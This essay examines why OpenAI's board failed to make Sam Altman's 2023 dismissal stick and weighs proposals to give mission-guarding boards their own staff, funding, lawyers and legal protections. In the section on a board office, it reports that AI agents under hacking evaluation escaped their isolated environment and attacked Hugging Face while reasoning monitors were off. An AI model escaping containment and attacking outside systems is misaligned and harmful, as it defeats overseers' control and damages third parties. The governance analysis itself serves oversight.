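# Proposals to give mission-guarding boards at AI companies leverage of their own

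## Why was the legal power to dismiss the chief executive not enough at OpenAI in 2023?

A mission-guarding board is a board or trust legally tasked with holding a company to a stated public purpose, even at the expense of profit. A few of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have one. At OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, it is a nonprofit board, and at its rival Anthropic it is a trust that elects most of the company's directors. These bodies are meant to give people with no financial stake in the business the final say when its mission and revenue conflict. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it had to take him back within five days.

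A nonprofit corporation has no owners. Its directors owe their duties to its mission, and they oversee the officers who run it. Choosing and judging the chief executive is among their most important jobs, as David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified to a California jury (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A nonprofit can also own a business, and the nonprofit's board then has authority over that business.

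OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the staff and computing power this required. So in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take outside investment, capped what investors could earn from it, and left the nonprofit's board in charge of everything, according to lawyers at the US firm Foley & Lardner.

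In 2023, OpenAI's commercial arm was a capped-profit company, not a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its business affects. Anthropic is a PBC. OpenAI's commercial arm became one in October 2025 and remained under the nonprofit's control (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

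Formal control means powers written into law, charters or contracts, such as the right to appoint and remove directors. Practical leverage is the ability to make a decision stick when management, staff, investors or partners oppose it. The Foley & Lardner article calls these *de jure* and *de facto* power, and its authors say they often have to remind themselves not to confuse the two. OpenAI's board had about as much formal control as a board can have. No shareholder could vote it out, and its investors had no seats on it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* also points out that in law a chief executive, however valuable, acts as the board's delegate.

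### From the vote to the reversal

The board had six members. Three were insiders: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

Much of what is known about their decision comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The trial put private text messages, board documents and sworn testimony on the public record. The texts are probably better evidence than the testimony, which came about two years or more after the event from people with reputations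 to defend.

Sutskever told the court that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year and had compiled evidence, at the board's request, of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*. Much of the material in his 52-page memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman was telling them.

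OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Thursday 16 November, a day earlier than the date usually given. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that day ending his employment and making Murati interim chief executive, as Field (2026) reported from the trial in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.

On Friday 17 November OpenAI (2023) published the board's announcement that it had dismissed Altman. The only reason given was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and the announcement included no example. The directors expected Brockman to step down as chairman but stay on as an employee. He quit the same day, and three more people followed him, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI and supplied critical computing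 power, learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

By Saturday evening angry investors were pressing for Altman's return, and Fortune (2023) reported that he might be close to getting it. Over the same weekend the company told its employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance, or with its financial, business, safety or security practices. It blamed a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board, as quoted in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023). This can't have helped the board, because a mission-guarding board can ask staff to accept a painful decision for the sake of the mission, and the staff had just been told that safety was not the issue.

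The directors also talked to Anthropic that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but the talks quickly collapsed. Sutskever remembers the other directors as more favourable than he was. In a reply quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner calls that false and denies having arranged the call with Anthropic.

On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Murati's complaints had helped lead to Altman's dismissal, and in testimony reported by Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she still described him as "creating chaos" and at times deceptive. But she would not defend the dismissal. By Toner's account, Murati wanted the board to legitimise the decision before she would serve, and "didn't realize that she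 was the wind". In a text to Altman, Murati called Shear "rando twitch guy". Shear held the post until 21 November, by the dates in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

In a statement that Sunday, the board still stood by its decision as the only way to defend the mission. Between early Sunday evening and Monday morning, Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could come back. At around 2:30 a.m., she told him the signs were "directionally very bad".

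Microsoft then gave OpenAI's staff another place to work. On Monday 20 November, *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) already described Altman and Brockman as Microsoft employees, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI to work under Altman. Staff circulated a letter to the board that demanded Altman's reinstatement and the directors' resignation, and the signatories threatened to leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier, also signed. Reports that Monday put the number of signatories in the hundreds. It later passed 750, which Foley & Lardner put at over 90% of the workforce.

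The employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture fund, was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and they had no other market for those shares. The dismissal derailed the sale, but within days Altman had returned and the sale was back on. No one knows how many employees signed for the money rather than out of loyalty to Altman, but signing served both motives.

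The settlement took shape on Tuesday 21 November, partly in a text thread between Altman and three Microsoft executives. GeekWire describes the version made public at the trial, with the names restored. The executives suggested candidates for a new board, and Nadella objected to two because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. By evening Altman was proposing a three-person board of Bret Taylor, formerly of Salesforce, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. Microsoft's president thought Summers too risky, and Altman asked the group, "can you guys live with it?"

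Microsoft had no seat or vote on OpenAI's board. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Formally, it could have, but Musk's lawyers took the same thread as proof of how much influence Microsoft had without formal control.

The proposed board took office. D'Angelo was the only director to stay. According to CNBC's *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board*, he reportedly played a major part in the negotiations. Accounts date Altman's return to either 21 or 22 November, probably because the agreement was reached so late in the day. Altman regained his board seat in 2024.

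The directors never lost their legal power. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three could have outvoted him and kept Altman out, but they would have been left with a company with almost no employees. The employees claimed in their letter that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with" the mission, and Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

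If a board exists to prevent a dangerous technology from being built badly, closing the company has to be one of its options. But Microsoft's offer made that option close to worthless, because the same people would have gone on with much the same work, under the same chief executive, at a company with no mission-guarding board. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan on the Monday that the board might have put the mission at risk by giving up control over where AI was heading.

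The new board commissioned an independent review from the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in March 2024. The review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary but not the report, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion against the evidence.

### What the board was missing

At each step the board was short of something that one of the current proposals would supply.

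| Moment | What the board lacked | Proposed measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2023: building a case | Facts from more than a few executives; much of the evidence came from Murati | Information that reaches the board without passing through the chief executive |
| Autumn 2023: choosing when to act | Seats that Altman and his allies could not threaten | Staggered terms and protection from removal |
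| 16 November: the vote | Sound advice on how to carry out a dismissal (what advice it took is in dispute) | Independent counsel, meaning lawyers whom the board chooses and who owe their duties to it |
| 17–19 November: the announcement and the silence after it | People to explain the decision to staff, investors and the press | A staff and budget of the board's own |
| 17–19 November: the handover | A successor who had agreed to take the job and defend the decision | An emergency succession plan |
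| 20 November: Microsoft's offer | Anything that departing staff would need and could not get at Microsoft | Computing power, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or intellectual property outside management's reach |
| 20–21 November: the letter | A reason for staff to stay, with their share sale in doubt until Altman returned | Pay and share-sale terms that do not depend on who is chief executive |

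Some observers would reject most of this table because they blame the board's conduct. Nadella called its handling of the dismissal "amateur city". The governance experts MacLellan interviewed listed elementary mistakes: the board was small and inexperienced, acted without its own chair, announced the news on a Friday afternoon, and told none of the investors. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that the process was rushed and that the board was inexperienced in board matters. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

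Critics have also questioned the board's use of lawyers. Foley & Lardner, writing before the review was finished, could not tell whether the directors had consulted anyone, and suspected that any consultation was cursory. Witnesses at the trial later blamed bad legal advice, which suggests that the directors did consult lawyers. The experts in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was more likely to blame.

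Other observers put more weight on what the board lacked. The Foley & Lardner article criticizes the directors harshly but still concludes that the real power lay with Altman. He had the support of the staff, the investors and a wide network of friends in Silicon Valley, and the share sale put his power at its peak. The article argues that a charismatic leader, or just a badly timed payout, can override even carefully planned controls. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article emphasizes the employees' revolt, which it compares to "informal unionization without the actual union".

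These two explanations overlap more than their supporters admit. The directors had reasons for the secrecy that nearly every critic counts as a blunder. Sutskever testified that he kept his memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions disappear. The directors also had reason to think that their majority would not last. Altman had been displeased by a paper of Toner's, and Sutskever has said that he at one point supported her leaving. With Toner gone, five directors would have remained, and Altman and Brockman would have needed one more vote for a majority. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced, argued that Altman could have used a temporary majority to appoint a friendly director, then more of them, until the majority was permanent. If that is right, waiting for the share sale to close or sounding out Microsoft first risked losing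 the power to act at all. A board with secure seats could have moved more slowly and talked to more people.

Still, the directors could have filled some of these gaps without spending any money. They could have given one concrete example of Altman's lack of candour, and settled with Murati before the vote whether she would stand behind the decision. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, says that the board came to distrust Altman and failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. A better explanation might have split the staff, but the company's largest investor would still have been able and willing to hire all of them over a weekend.

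## What would a board do with its own staff and budget, and who would pay?

The directors who dismissed Altman had no staff of their own, and most boards have little or none. Outside directors have other jobs and meet a few times a year. The chief executive usually shapes the agenda and management writes the papers, so management chooses which questions, options and figures the board sees. If a director distrusts a paper and asks for another, the same people will write it.

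The problem is worse on a safety committee because the subject is harder. Before an AI company releases a model, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities, interpret the results and summarise them for the directors. Directors can ask good questions about the summary, but nobody can tell from it whether the testers tried hard to draw out a dangerous ability or left out a test that went badly.

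### What a board office would do

A board office would be a small permanent staff that works for the directors, not the chief executive. Its most technical job would be to check safety evaluations. Before a release, its engineers would read the raw results, confirm that the company had tested the version it meant to release, rerun a sample of the tests, and send the committee a report that management had not edited.

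They would also ask about the conditions of the test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, used public reports to reconstruct the weeks before the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The software that monitors the models' written reasoning did not run on those evaluations. A reviewer who asked which monitors were switched on could have noticed the missing monitoring before the attack. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, about the earlier failures.

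A second job would be to track the company's promises. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, calls for a review at least once a year. By September 2026 the document was 17 months old and still described a corporate structure that no longer existed. OpenAI had also planned to update it before any model reached a "critical" level of capability, and in August it announced that an update was coming. On 1 September it designated its Astra model critical in cyber operations without having made the update. One employee with a list of dated promises could have alerted the directors months earlier.

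Not For Private Gain tracks, from outside the company, 20 commitments that OpenAI made when it restructured. It marks eight of them as "presumed compliant", mostly because there is no public evidence either way. Board staff with a right to see the relevant documents could check whether OpenAI has kept those eight.

The office would also prepare for disputes. It would keep a dated record of what management had told the directors, know which investors and senior staff to call, and work out what halting a release would cost. It would have a draft announcement ready with at least one concrete example, which OpenAI's directors of 2023 never gave. Most of this work is routine, and a board can do it even if it doesn't expect a dispute.

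### Who hires the staff, and who can dismiss them

These people can contradict management only if management can't end their careers. The simplest arrangement is for the committee to hire the head of the office, who reports to the committee's chair and hires everyone else. The committee would set everyone's pay, and only the committee could dismiss them. At OpenAI, the nonprofit, not the company, would employ them. Internal auditors at many large companies have a weaker version of this protection. The chief auditor answers to the board's audit committee on substance but to an executive on administrative matters such as budgets, so the executive can still apply pressure.

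A safety committee without its own staff would have to ask the company's researchers for technical help, and the company could fire them. In 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who had the kind of expertise such a committee would need. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the Safety and Security Committee that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. The letter gives only their side, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating.

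OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November 2026, in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine the company's models and safeguards on site. Employees of these outside groups don't depend on OpenAI for a career, but they don't work for the board either, so a director who wants a quick answer can't assign one of them to find it.

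A board office has drawbacks. Executives who expect the board's staff to use every document against them may write less down. Board staff who hope to work for the company later may scrutinize it less closely, which is an argument for a waiting period before they can take a job there. Directors could also come to rely on their own office's summaries as uncritically as they once relied on management's.

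### Two proposals from corporate law

The idea of giving a board its own staff is older than the AI companies. Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon, two professors of corporate law, set out one version in *Board 3.0* (2019). By their account, the first modern boards consisted mainly of the chief executive's colleagues and advisers. From the 1970s on, companies moved to boards of independent directors who monitor management. Gilson and Gordon think these directors are independent enough but have too little knowledge, too few resources and too little incentive to work hard.

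Gilson and Gordon model their proposal on private equity. When a private-equity fund buys a company, it puts its own people on the board, and the fund's analysts work through the company's figures for them, so these directors can respond to management's plan with their own calculations. Gilson and Gordon would give some directors of a public company the same support through a committee to review strategy and an analysis office that reports to it. The committee's members would give the job far more time and receive much of their pay in long-term stock. The remaining directors would go on monitoring as before.

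A mission-guarding board could copy private equity's use of analysts but not the way it pays directors. Gilson and Gordon want directors to care more about the long-term value of the shares, and a mission guardian must be able to act against that value. It is also hard to know how much of private equity's success comes from the analysts, because the fund owns the company and can replace its management. Without that power behind them, analysts might make directors better informed without helping them win disputes with management.

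Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, also law professors, went further in *Boards-R-Us* (2014). They proposed letting shareholders elect a firm, which they call a board service provider, to act as the company's board, much as companies hire firms to audit their accounts. The firm would decide which of its people did the work. It could employ specialists full-time and spread their cost over many clients, and failing one client could ruin its reputation with all of them. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI's nonprofit and its company, prevents this by requiring every director to be a natural person, but human directors could still hire such a firm to do their research.

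The economics look weaker for AI companies. Only a handful build the most capable models, so few clients would share the cost, and each would worry about a provider that also knew its rivals' secrets. A provider that wanted to keep a large contract might also hesitate to oppose the people who renew it. For a mission-guarding board, the nonprofit or trust would therefore have to choose and pay the provider without the involvement of the company's managers.

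### The audit-committee precedent

US law already requires listed companies to fund some of the work of one board committee, the audit committee. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 301, the audit committee appoints the outside auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The committee may also hire lawyers and other advisers it thinks it needs. The company must pay for them, and the committee decides how much funding is appropriate. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission extended the company's duty to pay to the committee's ordinary administrative expenses.

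So it is not unusual for a committee to spend the company's money checking on its management. But the rule that gives audit committees this right covers listed companies and was designed for financial reporting. If OpenAI lists its shares, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner, the company's audit committee will have this right by law, but the nonprofit's safety committee will not.

The evidence on whether the power changed anything is mixed. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 30 auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010). The auditors described audit committees as much more active, expert and powerful than before the Act, but some said management still had the most influence over hiring and dismissing auditors, which the Act had made the committee's job. These are auditors' impressions, and the Act changed several things at once, so the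 interviews don't show whether the funding rule caused the improvement.

Another reason for caution is that a board that hires its own experts doesn't necessarily get tougher. In *Executive Pay and "Independent" Compensation Consultants* (2010), Murphy and Sandino found that chief executives in their US sample earned more where the pay consultant worked for the board rather than for management, though they had expected the opposite. Perhaps boards that meant to pay generously wanted an independent adviser to defend the decision.

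### What OpenAI's nonprofit has so far

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has a contractual right that resembles the audit committee's. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research, AI models and the company's employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. A separate support agreement sets out the details, and the company cannot end it without the nonprofit's written consent.

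This is generous on paper, but nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so in a dispute over resources they would represent both sides. The employees the company lends would also presumably remain its employees, with careers that depend on its management.

The clause does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The *OpenAI Report Card*, in which critics graded the company a year after the deal, treats the clause as a duty to staff that committee properly, which is more than the text supports. But the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, so the board could decide that the committee needs 20 analysts, and the company would have to provide them.

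Within weeks, the Not For Private Gain coalition objected to leaving this to the board's discretion. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called it unrealistic to expect part-time directors alone to oversee a company with thousands of employees at the forefront of a fast-moving technology. The coalition asked for full-time staff and consulting experts so that the committee would be more than a "rubber stamp".

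The Foundation has since hired people, but for other work. In March 2026 Taylor named five hires in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. Jacob Trefethen would lead its work on life sciences, Wojciech Zaremba its programme on AI resilience (preparing society for the risks of AI), and Anna Makanju its work with civil society. The other two were a chief financial officer and a director of operations. Three of the five had worked at OpenAI. The Foundation was also looking for an executive director, and it still had no chief executive in September.

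Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that Taylor expected the OpenAI Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the following year through external grants and programmes. In August the Foundation described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 further roles. An undated version of its careers page lists 14 openings, including accountants, grant managers and a head of AI for Alzheimer's. The role closest to oversight is a programme officer for AI model safety, but that programme supports outside testing, standards and research.

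Of the five people named in March, three run programmes, two run the organisation and none has the stated job of overseeing the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any dedicated oversight staff as of September. The company may be lending employees to the committee under the support agreement, but neither side has published that agreement. Lawyers at the *Musk v. Altman* trial asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that ensuring safety was the company's role.

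Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified at the same trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that a part-time committee can do something without a visible staff, but it doesn't show how many problems the committee never heard about. In September the committee gained Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher with deep technical knowledge. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he hoped to provide "expertise and assistance". He may well ask better questions than his colleagues, but he is one director, and someone still has to find the answers.

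### Where the money could come from

A board office with 20 staff would cost $10 million a year if each cost $500,000, including benefits, equipment and office space. That cost per person is plausible for senior staff in San Francisco. The OpenAI Foundation's *Chief of Staff, AI Resilience* advertisement offered a salary of $244,000 to $336,000. Engineers who can find flaws in a safety evaluation would probably cost more, since the AI companies want to hire them too.

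Four sources could supply the $10 million, and they differ mostly in what happens after the board has angered the company.

| Source | How it works | What could cut it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly allocation | The company approves a budget for the office each year | Management proposes a smaller one next year |
| Contractual minimum | The company owes a fixed sum, or a fixed share of revenue, every year | The company withholds payment and the board has to sue |
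| Endowment | The company or nonprofit hands over a capital sum once, and trustees invest it in a broad mix of assets | Poor returns, or salaries that rise faster than the fund |
| Company shares | The guardian holds shares and sells some each year | A fall in the share price, including one that the guardian causes |

A yearly allocation is the easiest arrangement to agree on, but it is also the easiest to take away. It is much more secure if the board sets the amount, as audit committees do. A contractual minimum is better still, but enforcing it in court would take longer than the five days that OpenAI's board lasted after firing Sam Altman in 2023. The company could reduce the risk of a sudden cutoff by paying a year or two in advance. Meta has done something similar for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, by paying money into a trust.

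With an endowment, the company no longer has a payment to withhold, but the fund needs a large sum at the start. To last indefinitely, it can pay out only what it earns beyond the growth in its costs, so the capital it needs is the yearly cost divided by the difference between the rate of return and the growth rate of costs. With returns of 7% and costs growing at 3%, the fund can pay out 4% a year, so it needs $250 million to cover a yearly cost of $10 million. If salaries for AI specialists grew at 5% a year, the fund could pay out only 2% and would need $500 million.

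These amounts are small for the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain estimates that its stake in the company was worth about $190 billion after the March 2026 funding round. A $10 million office would cost 1% of the $1 billion that the Foundation planned to spend in a year, and a $250 million endowment would take about 0.13% of the stake. The Foundation can afford an oversight staff but has not decided to hire one, or at least has not announced one.

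The stake creates a different problem, because nearly all of this wealth is in shares of the company that the Foundation oversees. Suppose the $250 million endowment consisted of OpenAI shares, and the share price fell by 40% because the committee halted an important release. The fund would then be worth $150 million, a 4% payout would yield $6 million, and the office could pay 12 people instead of 20. If the trustees had held a broad mix of assets, the same decision would have cost the office almost nothing.

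The incentive is far larger for the Foundation as a whole. It loses about $1.9 billion when OpenAI's value falls 1%, enough to run the 20-person office for 190 years at today's cost. That money would otherwise go to research on Alzheimer's or protection against pandemics, so a conscientious director could want to avoid the loss without being greedy. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worry that the warrant favours speed where the public might need caution, and that it could bias the committee's decisions about releasing models.

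Owning shares gives a guardian some reason to be careful, since a disaster that ruined the company would also ruin the endowment. But the share price reflects only the harm that the company would have to pay for, and a mission guardian is partly meant to prevent harm to everyone else. OpenAI's directors also have a legal duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, regardless of the effect on the shares, but that duty doesn't protect their advisers' budget. Selling $250 million of shares and putting the proceeds in a separate, diversified fund would protect it, although almost all of the Foundation's $190 billion would still depend on the company's success.

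## Why would a board need its own lawyers?

Under the professional rules in US states, a company's lawyers represent the company itself, not the people who run it. But a company can only give instructions through people, usually its executives. The general counsel, the company's most senior lawyer, usually reports to the chief executive, who influences the general counsel's pay and can often fire them.

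This works well enough until the directors want to dismiss the chief executive. Legally, the general counsel should then help the directors, because the board has the final say over the company's goals. But if the directors back down, or have to reinstate the chief executive as OpenAI's board did in 2023, a general counsel who helped them will have to keep working for him.

The chief executive may also have asked the same lawyer the same question. In 2012 Eldon Klaassen, the founder and chief executive of the software company Allegro, asked its general counsel whether the board could dismiss him. That summer, an outside director asked a different law firm what would happen if the board did so (Jacobs, 2014, *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation*).

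Outside law firms that the company hires can have the same problem. In 2020 a committee of directors at the office-rental company WeWork sued SoftBank, its dominant investor, for abandoning a plan to buy up to $3 billion of WeWork shares. Management, led by a chief executive whom SoftBank had chosen, recommended adding new directors to decide whether the committee had the authority to sue. The committee asked to see management's communications with its lawyers about this, and management refused. The company's law firm told the court that it took direction from the chief executive and the chief legal officer. The committee said a lawyer at that firm had earlier urged it to sue.

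*In re WeWork Litigation* (Bouchard, 2020) held that management cannot decide on its own to keep the company's legal advice from directors. The directors' committee needed its own lawyers and about three months to win that ruling.

### What the lawyers would do before a dismissal

The most basic job of a board's own lawyers is to make sure that, if the board dismisses the chief executive, the dismissal is legally valid. In June 2007 three of the four directors of U.S. Energy Systems met in a company lawyer's office and agreed to remove the fourth, Asher Fogel, who was chief executive and chairman. In the boardroom, they told him that they would fire him if he did not resign by the end of the day, but they never held a vote. Two days later, before they had passed a formal resolution, Fogel used his powers as chief executive to call a shareholders' meeting to replace the three directors. In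 *Fogel v. U.S. Energy Systems, Inc., et al*, Chandler (2007) ruled that the dismissal was void and ordered the company to hold the meeting.

Allegro's directors were more careful. Their own law firm drafted the resolution, they voted on it at a regular board meeting, and the dismissal stood. They had not warned Klaassen because he still had access to the company's intellectual property, bank accounts and employees. Delaware's Supreme Court held that they did not have to tell him beforehand that a regular meeting would consider his removal. One director had given Klaassen a false reason for inviting the general counsel to the meeting, but the court held that deception would make the dismissal voidable at most, meaning it stands unless someone challenges it in time. Klaassen had gone along with the dismissal for months and advised on his successor's employment contract. A board can therefore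 plan a dismissal in secret, though it is safer not to lie about it.

A mission-guarding board also needs advice on what its duties allow. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI's directors could have let the company collapse for the sake of its mission. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article argues that nonprofit directors must follow the charitable mission, even if it is vague. Foley & Lardner doubted that the directors could put the interests of "all of humanity" first and ignore the subsidiary's investors and employees. A board should get its own lawyers' answer before a crisis like OpenAI's, in which 700 employees threatened to leave. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert they chose with reasonable care.

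Lawyers can also gather evidence for a board. They can interview witnesses, preserve messages, and separate what each person saw from what they heard secondhand. OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale to do this after the crisis. If the old board had hired a firm in October 2023, it would have had a file of evidence before the vote.

With such a file, the board can publicly give an example of misconduct and be fairly confident of defending the claim in court. Lawyers don't always help with this, because they tend to prefer saying less. Foley & Lardner describe OpenAI's announcement as meticulously worded to show that the directors had met their duty of care, but it persuaded almost nobody who mattered.

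Counsel can also read the contracts with investors and partners in advance, work out how each could respond to a board decision, and call their lawyers within the hour. Foley & Lardner point out that a director might see a few dozen such crises in a career, while experienced advisers see dozens a year. A good lawyer could have warned OpenAI's directors that Microsoft might hire the staff, but probably couldn't have stopped Microsoft from doing so.

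### When the chief executive can read the board's legal advice

Attorney-client privilege is the right to keep confidential communications with a lawyer from an opponent. When the board of a Delaware corporation plans to remove a chief executive who is also a director, privilege usually doesn't protect the board's legal advice from him.

The rule goes back to *Kirby v. Kirby* (1987), a dispute among four siblings over their family's charitable foundation. One of them removed the other three from the board. The three asked for the legal advice the foundation had received while they were still directors, and the court gave them access to it. All the directors were responsible for running the foundation, so together they had been the lawyers' client, and nobody can assert privilege against the client. The foundation was a nonprofit subject to Delaware law, so the rule also matters to OpenAI's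 nonprofit board, which is subject to the same law.

*Moore Business Forms v. Cordant* (1996) shows how hard it is to get round the rule informally. Moore, Cordant's largest shareholder, had chosen one of its three directors. The other two took legal advice without him and then decided that Cordant should buy Moore out. Cordant argued that the director had voluntarily stepped out of some discussions, so everyone had understood that certain information was off limits to him. *But I Was the Client* (Schachter and Sarola, 2009) explains that the court rejected this because only a prior agreement could have limited the director's right to the advice. Moore could see the advice too, because the director sat on the board as its representative.

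*Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (Laster, 2013) applied the rule to a board that had deliberated in secret. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest shareholder. After that shareholder announced that it would put up its own candidates for the board, the other directors worked on a deal to restructure the company's finances. When Kalisman asked, they told him that nothing was happening. He learned of the deal on 29 March 2013, and they approved it at a meeting the next day. The judge let them withhold only the legal advice from after that meeting. Relations had probably soured earlier, but the directors could not benefit from an earlier date because they had misled Kalisman.

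Laster listed three ways in which a board can keep legal advice from one of its members:

- The director agrees to it in advance. How far directors can sign away their access is unsettled.
- The board openly forms a committee without him, and he knows about it. The committee can then hire its own lawyers, and privilege covers their advice at least as far as its continuing work requires.
- His interests and the company's have become so opposed that he can no longer reasonably think the board's lawyers are also acting for him. The board can bring this about by telling him so.

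Removing a director does not let the company withhold legal advice it received while he was on the board. In a later case, the futures exchange FairX had quietly shut out a director, Ira Weiss, who wanted to look for better offers before the company was sold. Investors removed him the day after he formally demanded information. Laster (2023), in *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC*, held that the company could not claim privilege for advice from Weiss's time on the board, even against the investment funds he represented.

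If the four OpenAI directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023 took advice from the company's or the board's lawyers beforehand, Altman and Brockman probably had a right to see it, because they were directors too. The four could have protected the advice by forming a committee or declaring that Altman's interests were opposed to the company's, but he would have learned from either step what they were planning. Hiring lawyers personally would have been safer, since Altman would never have been those lawyers' client, but the four might have had to pay the bill themselves.

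A board can avoid this dilemma by setting up, years earlier, a standing committee of outside directors with its own law firm and a written remit that includes the chief executive's performance and removal. He would know that the committee existed, but its existence would tell him nothing about any particular plan. When he joins the board, he could also sign an agreement that he will not see advice about his own position. A court might still want more disclosure than this, because Laster did not settle how much such a committee must tell the other directors. It would be simpler to keep the chief executive off the board, although any director allied with him would still have the usual right to the advice.

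Not every court follows Delaware. Schachter and Sarola found support for Delaware's approach in Montana and New York, but courts in Nebraska, Wisconsin and Colorado had sided with the current board or management. The Nebraska court let a board majority withhold legal advice even from a sitting director.

Attorney-client privilege matters most once there is a lawsuit, and there was none when OpenAI's board lost. Even perfect confidentiality would not have kept the staff on the board's side. But it would have let the directors ask their lawyers blunt questions and get written answers while they were still deciding.

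### Who pays when someone sues the directors

On 20 November 2023, Reuters reported that some OpenAI investors were exploring a lawsuit against the board. Even a weak lawsuit can frighten a director who has no shares in the company and could face years of legal bills. Three protections make such a threat easier for directors to ignore.

| Protection | What it pays | Who can withdraw or refuse it |
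| --- | --- | --- |
| Indemnification | The organisation covers a director's legal costs and, in suits by outsiders, settlements and judgments as well | A later board, unless the bylaws or a contract make payment compulsory |
| Advance payment of costs | The organisation pays the lawyers as the case goes on, and the director promises to repay the money if it turns out that he had no right to it | A later board can change the rule for future decisions; for past ones it can usually only refuse to pay and make the director sue |
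| Liability insurance | An insurer pays, including in some cases where the organisation cannot or will not | Whoever buys the policy, by not renewing it or by accepting worse terms |

Under Delaware law a director who wins a case has a right to recover his costs. Otherwise the organisation may indemnify him only if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed that he was not acting against its interests. If directors leave as part of a settlement, as three of OpenAI's did, their successors may judge whether they met that standard. The directors therefore need a contract that requires the organisation to indemnify them wherever the law allows it.

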